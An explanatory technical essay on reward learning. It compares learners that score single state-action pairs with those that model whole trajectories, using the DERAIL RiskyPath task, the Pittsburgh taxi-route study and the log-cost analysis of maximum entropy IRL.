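# Risky paths and learned rewards: scoring single state-action pairs compared with scoring whole trajectories

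## What a reward learner scores, and where risk comes in

In reward learning, a machine learning algorithm infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements and expresses it as a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to what an agent does. A second algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. The approach exists because few goals are easy to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear exactly which function, and a simple substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

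A reward learner, meaning any algorithm that makes this inference, can score single state-action pairs or whole trajectories. A state-action pair is one situation and the action taken in it. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The difference matters most when actions are risky, because a system that misinterprets risky actions may take a path that sometimes ends in disaster.

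### States, paths and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $I$ over starting states, a horizon that fixes the number of steps, a reward $r(s,a,s')$, and a transition distribution $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

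$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_t \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The expected return of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces, weighted by probability.

Suppose a walker wants to reach the far bank of a frozen pond. She can go round through the woods in two steps, with a reward of −4 for the effort of entering the woods and +10 for arriving on the far bank. Or she can cross the ice in one step, with a 90% chance that it holds and she gets +10, and a 10% chance that it breaks and she gets −50. Without discounting, going round has a certain return of 6, and crossing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. An agent that maximises expected return therefore goes round, while an agent that considers only the best possible outcome crosses the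 ice, because 10 is more than 6.

The pond has stochastic dynamics, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. A crossing that ends dry on the far side is a lucky trajectory, meaning its high return came from a gamble that happened to succeed.

The rewards here attach to single steps, but the agent takes later steps into account by adding the rewards up along the path. The first step onto the ice has an average reward of +4, against −4 for the first step into the woods, yet the walk round has the higher expected return over the whole path. Heavy discounting can reverse this ranking. From the near bank, the walk round is worth −4 + 10γ, so the ice has the higher expected return when γ is below 0.8.

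### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations of a task. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Gleave and Toyer stress. A person who always walks round the pond may dread cold water or may like the woods, and under a reward of zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, but the learner has to guess the rewards of states the demonstrator never entered. To choose among the candidates, the algorithm needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward would act, including what mistakes they would make.

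Comparisons ask less of the person, who only has to recognise good behaviour and need not produce it. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run side by side. The agent acts, a person sees pairs of clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, and a neural network adjusts its predicted reward $\hat r$ to fit the answers. The link between reward and answer is a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a pairwise contest:

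$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. If the predicted rewards sum to 2 over one clip and to 1 over the other, the model puts the chance that the person prefers the first clip at about 73%. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time per task.

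Neither demonstrations nor comparisons are better on every task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of small diagnostic tasks for learners of this kind. In one task, the expert starts at the root of a branching tree, and the learner starts partway down a branch that the expert never takes. The demonstrations don't show which leaf on that branch is better, and only the comparison-based method succeeded. In another task, reward comes only after ten correct choices in a row. The comparison-based method did worse there than the methods with demonstrations, because it first had to find the right sequence by chance.

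Researchers have since widened the range of feedback used to learn rewards. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds learning from goal states, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also covers scalar evaluations and ratings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models many kinds of feedback as a more or less rational choice from a set of options, where the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two clips shown. Nobody lists the options for a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues take them to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. They warn that a learner can get such an unlisted set wrong and infer a worse reward as a result.

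### Four meanings of "level"

Researchers who call a method state-action-level or trajectory-level may be referring to any of four features, and the same method can be state-action-level in one feature and trajectory-level in another.

The phrase may describe the form of the reward function. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and a trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Jeon and colleagues instead assign one reward to each whole trajectory, which allows scores that no sum over steps could reproduce. Christiano and colleagues use an intermediate form for Atari games, where the reward depends on the preceding four observations, and they note that a recurrent network could take in the entire sequence.

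It may instead describe the unit of human feedback: a state-action pair, a segment of a trajectory, or a full episode. Christiano and colleagues chose segments of one to two seconds because people compared them nearly as fast as single states, and the answers helped the learner significantly more. Earlier researchers had asked about whole trajectories, and switching to segments let Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Their raters judged segments, but the network learned a score for each step, so the unit of feedback does not determine the form of the reward.

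The behaviour model is a separate matter again. Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp R(\tau).$$

Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) assigns a probability to each action, given the state in which the demonstrator takes it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),$$
$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

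$Q$ is the value of taking an action now, averaged over the states it might lead to, and $V$ is a softened maximum of $Q$ over the available actions. The softening allows for a demonstrator who sometimes errs. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models agree when the starting state and every transition are certain, so any disagreement between them comes from randomness in the starting state or the transitions.

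A recorded demonstration is compatible with either model. In a footnote to their trajectory-based account, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant in which the person chooses actions and $Q$ replaces the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses both, modeling demonstrations as choices of state-action pairs and comparisons as choices between trajectories.

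Finally, once the agent has a reward, it normally maximises expected return, sometimes with an entropy bonus for varied actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an equivalent form of expected return, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. A disaster therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy runs into it. Other objectives give extra weight to the best case, and in the pond example they send the walker onto the ice.

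Six common methods fall out as follows.

| Method | Form of the reward | Unit of feedback | Behaviour model | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | Score per step | Demonstrated episodes | Probability for each whole trajectory | Under its own model, a target that leans to the best case when dynamics are stochastic |
| MCE IRL | Score per step | Demonstrated episodes | Probability for each action given the state | Expected return plus an entropy bonus |
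| Behavioural cloning | None | Pairs from demonstrations | Probability for each action given the state | No reward; the policy copies the demonstrator |
| GAIL | Classifier score per pair | Pairs from demonstrations | Per action, by way of MCE IRL | Expected sum of scores, with an optional entropy bonus |
| AIRL | Score per pair, or per transition | Pairs or transitions from demonstrations | Per action or per trajectory, depending on the derivation | Expected sum of scores plus an entropy bonus |
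| Learning from comparisons | Score per step | Choice between two segments | Probability of preferring a segment, from its summed reward | Expected sum of predicted rewards |

The MaxEnt IRL entry in the last column describes how the model assumes a demonstrator behaves, and any policy derived directly from that assumption. The learned reward is an ordinary per-step function, and an engineer could give it to a planner that maximises expected return.

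Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning, without using rewards. Ho and Ermon's GAIL trains a classifier (the discriminator) to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that these rewards may not correspond to any true reward. They serve to match the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's.

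AIRL, short for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, gives the classifier a particular shape so that a usable reward can come out of it:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

with $f$ as the learned score. Its predecessor classified whole trajectories. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that gave high-variance estimates and very poor learning, which is why AIRL classifies single pairs. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes AIRL as a move from entire trajectories to single pairs. The theory behind it is less tidy. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from a likelihood over whole trajectories with the transition probabilities multiplied in, while Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL can be derived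 from MCE IRL, though many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments. AIRL is therefore a step-level method in what it classifies, and arguably something else in what it assumes about the demonstrator.

### The natural guess, and the test

Under some conditions, an agent rewarded at each step collects points without regard for where its path ends. Scoring the whole trajectory takes the ending into account, so most people would guess that scoring step by step is more dangerous.

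Ho and Ermon observe that behavioural cloning suffers from compounding error, where a small mistake carries the learner into states the expert never visited, and the learner makes larger mistakes there because it has no data. They argue that IRL avoids this because its cost function ranks entire trajectories instead of fitting decisions one timestep at a time. Their experiments on nine control tasks are mostly consistent with this. On a simulated humanoid, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On a simpler reaching task, though, cloning needed less data than GAIL. But GAIL also scores single state-action pairs. Its advantage over cloning is that it trains the policy on the long-run sum of those scores. The humanoid result is therefore evidence for looking ahead, but it doesn't settle whether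 to score steps or whole paths, and it concerns compounding error, which is a different problem from taking a bad gamble.

The standard test involving gambles, the RiskyPath task in the suite by Freire and colleagues, gave the opposite result. MaxEnt IRL did badly, MCE IRL did well, and the remaining methods, which Freire and colleagues describe as looking at state-action pairs individually, avoided the risky behaviour. MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL both learn a per-step reward from an optimal expert's demonstrations, so neither the form of the reward nor the unit of feedback can explain the gap between them.

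## The risky-path task and its results

RiskyPath is one of nine small tasks that Freire and colleagues compare to unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on one piece of code at a time. A benchmark with simulated robots is more realistic, but a low score on it can have many causes. A low score on RiskyPath has very few possible causes, because the task has so few states that a learner can keep a separate number for each, and the main difficulty is that one action has an uncertain result.

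### Four states and a shortcut

The agent starts in state $s_0$ and has two actions and a horizon of five steps. In $s_0$, one action always takes it to $s_1$, where it can stay or move on to the goal, $s_2$. The other is a shortcut that leads to the goal half of the time and to a disaster state, $s_3$, the other half. The agent can't leave $s_2$ or $s_3$. The reward for each step is 1 in $s_2$, $-100$ in $s_3$, and 0 in $s_0$ and $s_1$.

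Adding up the reward of the state that the agent occupies at each of the five steps, without discounting, gives these returns:

| Route | States occupied | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_2, s_2$ | 3 |
| Shortcut, lucky | $s_0, s_2, s_2, s_2, s_2$ | 4 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | $s_0, s_3, s_3, s_3, s_3$ | −400 |
| Shortcut, on average | Half lucky, half unlucky | −198 |

The shortcut scores one point more than the safe route if the agent is lucky, because the agent reaches the goal one step sooner, and 403 points less if it is unlucky. The shortcut would therefore be worth taking only if the chance of bad luck were below 1 in 404, but the task sets it at 1 in 2. Counting the reward on each of five arrivals instead gives 4 for the safe route, 5 for the lucky shortcut and −500 for the unlucky one, which leaves their order unchanged.

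When the agent lands in $s_3$, the episode continues, and the agent stays there and loses another 100 at every remaining step. Because every episode has the same length, RiskyPath avoids a separate flaw that Freire and colleagues test with a task called EarlyTerm. Many implementations give the end of an episode a value of zero, so an agent with negative learned rewards ends the episode as soon as it can, and an agent with positive ones prolongs it, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

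The paper is inconsistent about where the shortcut leads. In the main text and the diagram it leads to $s_2$ or $s_3$, but in the appendix's formal specification it leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$. The main text is almost certainly right. Under the appendix's rule, no action leads to $s_3$ from any other state, so a task rebuilt from the appendix alone would have no risk of disaster. The shortcut would return 3.5 on average, against 3 for the safe route, so an optimal expert would take it and an over-optimistic learner would lose nothing by doing the same. The poor result for MaxEnt IRL would then be hard to explain.

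### How the experiment worked

The experiments on the suite covered eleven learners, counting variants: one version each of MaxEnt IRL, MCE IRL and behavioural cloning, three each of GAIL and AIRL, and two of the comparison-based method that Christiano and colleagues introduced. As a baseline, Freire and colleagues trained PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the true reward. They used open-source code, left most settings at their defaults and did no tuning. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 timesteps with 15 random seeds.

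The experiments used no human demonstrators or raters. On tasks with discrete states, the expert was a policy that Freire and colleagues computed with value iteration, a procedure that works backwards from later states to find the best action in each one. Each learner that uses demonstrations received as many timesteps of expert behaviour as it ran for. On RiskyPath this came to 100,000 episodes, all with the same sequence of states because the optimal route involves no chance. The comparison-based learner used clips of its own policy's behaviour, which were judged by the true reward instead of a human rater.

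This design rules out two simple explanations for a learner that takes the shortcut. The learner can't have had too few demonstrations, because all 100,000 contain the same information. It also can't have copied a reckless expert, because no demonstration includes the shortcut.

Freire and colleagues scored each learned policy by its expected return, which they could calculate exactly because the task is so small. They rescaled the returns so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. A policy that picks actions at random takes the shortcut in half of its episodes and lands in the disastrous state $s_3$ in a quarter of them, which brings its expected return down to about −98. On this scale, a policy that always takes the shortcut scores about −0.99, and one that takes it in one episode out of twenty and the safe route in the rest scores about 0.90.

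An agent that moves to $s_1$ and stays there scores 0.97, even though it never reaches the goal. A high score on RiskyPath is therefore good evidence that a policy avoids the gamble, but not much evidence that it does anything else well.

### What happened

MaxEnt IRL was the only learner that did badly. Freire and colleagues had predicted this because, under its model, the demonstrator could have chosen to bring about a lucky trajectory.

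The comparison between MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL is the most informative part of the result, because the two differ in little besides the behaviour model. Both implementations come from the same software library, and according to the appendix both learn a reward that depends only on the state, although the main text groups them with methods that learn state-action rewards. A gap between them on a task with one uncertain action is therefore about as clear a sign as this kind of experiment can give that the whole-trajectory model handles chance badly.

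However, the score measures what the policy earns, not what reward the algorithm inferred. Freire and colleagues warn that the learner may wrongly conclude that the reward favours the risky path. A poor score could come from that mistake, but it could also come from a learner that inferred a tolerable reward and then planned as though it could control the outcomes of random transitions. To tell the two apart, one would have to give the reward that MaxEnt IRL learned to a planner that maximises expected return and see which path the agent takes.

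On other tasks in the suite, different implementations of the same algorithm gave opposite results. In the version of EarlyTerm where every state earns +1, the agent should keep the episode going. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on this version, while another did worse than random. In the version where every state earns −1, the agent should end the episode early, and the ranking reversed. On Parabola, a task in which the agent follows a curve, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random.

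The experiments included only one implementation each of MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL. Using fifteen seeds reduces the risk that the results come from an unusual initialisation, but a bug would affect all fifteen runs. A bug is unlikely here because the mathematics predicts the same failure.

### Do the successful learners look at single pairs?

In a figure caption, Freire and colleagues explain that the remaining methods "look at state-action pairs individually, instead of looking at trajectories." This explanation is accurate for some of the methods and wrong for at least one. Taken literally, it would mean that scoring single pairs protects a system from gambles, and a reader could easily apply that lesson to quite different systems.

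The risky-path task suits behavioural cloning best. Cloning only has to learn which action the expert took in $s_0$ and $s_1$. Both actions have deterministic results, so a policy that has learned them never leaves the states in its data and avoids the compounding error that hurts cloning on longer tasks. Across the whole suite, cloning tended to score either close to the expert or close to random. The near-random results included Parabola and a sorting task, both of which have continuous states and require the learner to generalise to unseen situations.

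The caption is only half right about GAIL and AIRL, because the agent maximises the sum of the classifier's scores over the whole episode. In one AIRL variant, the reward depends only on the state, so looking at state-action pairs seems unlikely to be what protects that learner.

The result for the comparison-based learner, which learns from choices between clips of behaviour, directly contradicts the caption. The experiment used the true reward to choose between clips, so a clip of a full lucky shortcut would beat a clip of the full safe route by 4 to 3. If judging stretches of behaviour were enough to make a learner gamble, this one should have gambled, but it did not. It has the advantage of also receiving clips that end in $s_3$, which lose by hundreds of points and so give it direct evidence about a state that the demonstrations never include.

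Results on another task suggest that some pair-scoring learners may pass RiskyPath without handling chance correctly. In InitShift, the branching-tree task, the learner starts on a branch that the expert never visits. The expert always takes action 1, but the best choice from the learner's starting point is action 0. Learners that inferred state-action rewards from the demonstrations did worse than random there. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the learned rewards, which tended to reward action 1 itself because it was the only action in the data. The learners with state-only rewards scored closer to random.

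On RiskyPath the same habit produces the right answer. The expert takes action 0 in $s_0$ and again in $s_1$, and the shortcut is action 1. A learner that gives credit to action 0 because the expert used it will take the safe route even if it has no estimate of how bad $s_3$ is or how often the shortcut leads there. This can't explain every pass, because MCE IRL and one of the AIRL variants pass with state-only rewards. But a pair-scoring learner could pass by imitating the expert, without handling risk properly. The experiment has no condition that would distinguish the two, such as changing the shortcut after training and making the learner evaluate it again.

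### How far a four-state task goes

Failing a task this easy is more informative than passing it. The states are few, the demonstrations are perfect and the gamble is terrible, so a method that still takes the shortcut has a flaw that better data wouldn't fix. Avoiding the shortcut shows only that a method won't accept a 50% chance of losing 400 points to gain one point, and it could pass even if it underestimated the chance of loss by a factor of a hundred.

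Rarer disasters would be a harder test, particularly for the comparison-based learner. Currently, a quarter of the episodes from a random policy end in $s_3$, so bad outcomes are common in the early clips. If the shortcut failed one time in a hundred, its average return would be about −0.04, still well below 3, but only one random episode in two hundred would end in disaster. The learner might then encounter many successful shortcuts before its first failure.

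Results on the rest of the suite suggest that the method may struggle in that case. They varied widely from seed to seed, and Freire and colleagues suspect that the policy settles too early on behavior that currently looks good and stops producing the clips that would correct it. The most reliable of the three modifications they tried was to have the agent take a random action 10% of the time while it generated clips, which kept returns comparable to the original or raised them substantially. A bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs also helped where the goal was hard to find, but it led to poor results on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much. Exploration in RiskyPath was never hard enough to require either change.

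The expert is artificial as well. It maximises expected return exactly, whereas a person might avoid the shortcut out of fear when it was worth the risk, or take it out of impatience. RiskyPath includes no such demonstrators, so it can't show how a learner would interpret them. It also can't show how often the error of MaxEnt IRL matters in practice, which depends on how random the real environment is and whether its lucky outcomes look as tempting as they do here.

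The task remains publicly available in seals, the software package for the suite, according to the package's documentation page *Diagnostic Tasks*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that as of June 2025 the seals code had last changed in September 2023 and its developers still called it an early beta.

The package also includes adapted versions of widely used robot benchmarks. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, the library that supplied the MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL code, gives results on several of them. DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, has a mean normalised score of 0.995 across five simulated walking and swimming robots. Scores like that show that a method can reproduce skilled movement, but not that it would turn down a bad bet. Freire and colleagues could not have repeated their comparison on the robots, because the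 versions of MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL that they tested run only on tasks with a short list of states and actions.

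## The original case for modelling whole paths

MaxEnt IRL, the only learner that did badly on RiskyPath, came out of a project on taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict which route a driver would take to a known destination, and to recommend good routes to other people. They gave probabilities to whole paths because they thought some existing methods left it ambiguous which behaviour to predict, while others made a route less likely just because the roads along it had more forks.

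### From feature counts to path probabilities

The method describes each stretch of road by features such as its length, speed limit and number of lanes. The reward for driving along a stretch is a weighted sum of its features, with learned weights $\theta$. Adding up the features along a path $\tau$ gives its feature counts $f_\tau$, so the undiscounted return of the path is $R(\tau)=\theta^\top f_\tau$.

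In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had proposed looking for behaviour with the same average feature counts as the demonstrations:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f_\tau=\tilde f,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average over the demonstrated paths. Because the return is a weighted sum of the counts, any two patterns of driving with the same average counts earn the same average return, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the counts therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if it never finds out what those standards are.

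Many patterns of driving have the same counts. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver goes in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges on one trip, and avoids interstates and bridges on all the others.

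Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, removes the ambiguity by looking for a reward that makes the demonstrated route clearly better than every alternative. Often no such reward exists, because drivers make mistakes and respond to things the features leave out.

Ziebart and colleagues instead used the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes set out in 1957. Among the distributions that fit the data, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Gleave and Toyer mention a justification based on a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. In this game, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens.

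Suppose that four routes lead to work, two of them cross a bridge, and a driver uses a bridge on 30% of trips. Maximum entropy gives each bridge route 15% and each of the other two 35%. Putting the whole 30% on one bridge route would also match the data, but nothing in the data favours that route over the other bridge route.

With more features, the same calculation needs Lagrange multipliers, a standard device for finding a maximum under constraints. The learner maximises entropy while requiring that the feature counts match and that the probabilities sum to 1. With a multiplier for each feature, collected in $\theta$, and another, $\lambda$, for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

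$$-\log P(\tau)-1+\theta^\top f_\tau+\lambda=0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}=\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp R(\tau)$ over all possible paths. The multipliers become the reward weights. In the bridge example, the weight on crossing a bridge is $\log(15/35)$, or about −0.85. Paths with equal returns have equal probabilities, and each extra point of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derives the formula by choosing the path distribution that stays closest to the environment's own transition probabilities, which is equivalent when every transition is certain.

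The learner adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The slope for each weight is the demonstrated count of that feature minus the count the model currently predicts. If taxi drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The adjustment stops when the counts match. In a deterministic setting, this problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

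The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all isn't practical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination and compute, for each state, the sum of $\exp R$ over every way of continuing from there. The probability of an action is the share of that sum from paths that begin with that action. The whole-path model therefore also gives a probability for each turn, which accounts for all the routes beyond it, not just the best one.

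### Label bias

Two earlier methods, by Ramachandran and Amir and by Neu and Szepesvári, both from 2007, worked one action at a time. They assumed that

$$P(a\mid s)\propto\exp Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then behaving optimally. On a road map, that is simply the return of the best route that begins with that turn. Ramachandran and Amir used the formula to work out how plausible each candidate reward was, given the demonstrations. Neu and Szepesvári adjusted the reward until the predicted action probabilities came close to the observed ones.

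The formula ignores how many good routes lie beyond a turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 begin with the same turn and separate later, while route 3 begins with a different turn. At A, the best route beyond either turn has the same return, so the action model gives each turn 50%. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The path model gives each route a third, so the shared first turn gets two thirds. The figure in the 2008 paper illustrates this case, and Ziebart and colleagues give the same percentages for the action model. They add that the action model's probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, because the forks then come in a different order.

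This fault is called label bias, a name from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. It can also reverse a ranking. If routes 1 and 2 each have a return half a point higher than route 3, the action model still makes route 3 the most likely of the three:

| Route | Action model, equal returns | Path model, equal returns | Action model, routes 1 and 2 better by 0.5 | Path model, routes 1 and 2 better by 0.5 |
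|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 38% | 23% |

A wrong prediction can lead a reward learner to infer a wrong reward. Suppose that drivers use the three routes equally often. The action model predicts that 50% of drivers would take route 3 if the returns were equal, but only a third do. If a learner that relies on this model treats routes 1 and 2 as equally good, it will assign route 3 a return that is lower by $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points, although the drivers have no such preference.

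People may not spread themselves evenly over routes. The path model counts every distinct path as a separate option, however much two of them overlap. But if routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last hundred metres, many drivers would think of them as one route with two endings, and 50, 25 and 25 would be the better prediction. The example shows that the action model can break the link between return and probability, but we need data to tell which model describes drivers better.

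Label bias comes from judging each turn by the best route beyond it. Not every model that assigns probabilities to actions has this fault, since MCE IRL gives the same path probabilities as MaxEnt IRL when outcomes are certain. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a later review by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues of their own work, describes a separate problem with fitting the 2007 models. The search for the most likely weights isn't convex, and the resulting model isn't guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator.

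### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over twelve weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS points to a road map, divided the records into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% that were too short or too noisy, or that went round in circles. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

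Ziebart and colleagues modelled the map as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of moving from one segment to the next at an intersection. The destination was a state with no further costs. Each path had 22 features for the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights could apply to every trip.

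Each model predicted the route of a test trip from the trip's start and end points. Ziebart and colleagues measured the share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes matched, and the share of trips on which the two routes matched for at least 90% of the distance. For the two models that give probabilities, the researchers also reported the average log probability of the routes drivers took, where a number closer to zero is better.

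| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model's weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Whole-path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The whole-path model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant. But it led the action model by only 1.49 percentage points in distance matched. About 0.44 points of that gap disappear if one keeps the action model's learned weights and uses them just to find the highest-scoring route. The remaining 1.05 points arise because the two models learned different weights, which could come from label bias during training or from the harder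 search.

The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that the whole-path model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action model did. Label bias should affect this measure more, since it can distort the probabilities of many routes without changing which one ranks highest. However, the paper's text refers to the training set when describing this figure, while the caption of the results table refers to withheld paths. Withheld paths would be better evidence, but with only 22 features and well over a thousand training trips, neither model could memorise much about particular routes.

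No model could have matched every trip, because drivers disagree about which route to take. The companion paper cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no more than eight chose the same route under any set of conditions.

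Other changes to the model made more difference than the switch from actions to paths. In the later review, Ziebart and colleagues report that adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the distance matched to 82.6%. In the same comparison, models that predicted the next turn from the destination and the driver's position or recent road segments matched only about 62%, about ten points less than a planner that picked the fastest route. Those models did not add up costs along the road ahead. Most of the benefit in the taxi results therefore seems to come from planning a complete route with learned costs, which the 2007 action models also did.

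Snoswell and colleagues later studied taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, using a map with 292,604 road segments and deterministic transitions. They argue that the algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the expected feature counts needed for learning, and they wrote an exact version. The exact version predicted the Porto routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than always taking the shortest route. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. One possible reason is that the Pittsburgh study trained the model on a limited set of reasonably good paths, whereas the published algorithm includes all paths up to a fixed length. Since the exact version fits the same whole-path formula, the Porto results are evidence against the 2008 algorithm and not against the formula. They provide no evidence that modelling paths is better than modelling actions, because the comparison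 included no action model.

In the road models for both cities, a driver who chose a turn always reached the road segment it led to. Real journeys involve chance, mostly in how long each segment takes, but in the Pittsburgh study Ziebart and colleagues put the expected duration into the cost of the segment. The model would therefore treat a bridge that is usually quick but occasionally blocked like one that is always a little slow. The taxi study is fair evidence that whole-path modelling beats an action model based on best-route values when actions have certain results. Its advantage was small in choosing the route and larger in estimating the route's probability.

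For actions with uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's probability by the probabilities of its transitions. They justified this approximation by assuming that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour. That assumption could not be tested with the taxi data, and it doesn't hold on RiskyPath, where the expert avoids the shortcut because its outcome is random.

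## Why a whole-trajectory model mistakes luck for choice

Ziebart and colleagues accounted for uncertain results by multiplying the transition probabilities into the whole-trajectory model. Gleave and Toyer show that the adjusted model describes a demonstrator who can choose how chance events turn out. On RiskyPath, such a demonstrator would usually take the shortcut, even knowing exactly how bad the disaster state is.

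### The log cost of a lucky outcome

Without discounting, the adjusted model gives a path $\tau$ the probability

$$\hat p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,I(s_0)\prod_t \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp R(\tau),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any positive number $x$ equals $\exp(\log x)$, so the chance factors can move inside the exponential:

$$\hat p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(R(\tau)+\log I(s_0)+\sum_t \log \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

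The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so an unlikely transition now subtracts a penalty from the return. Gleave and Toyer call this penalty a "log cost". It is zero for a certain transition, $\log 2$ (about 0.69 points) for an even chance, and 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million chance. The penalty grows slowly as the odds get worse, and a large enough return always outweighs it.

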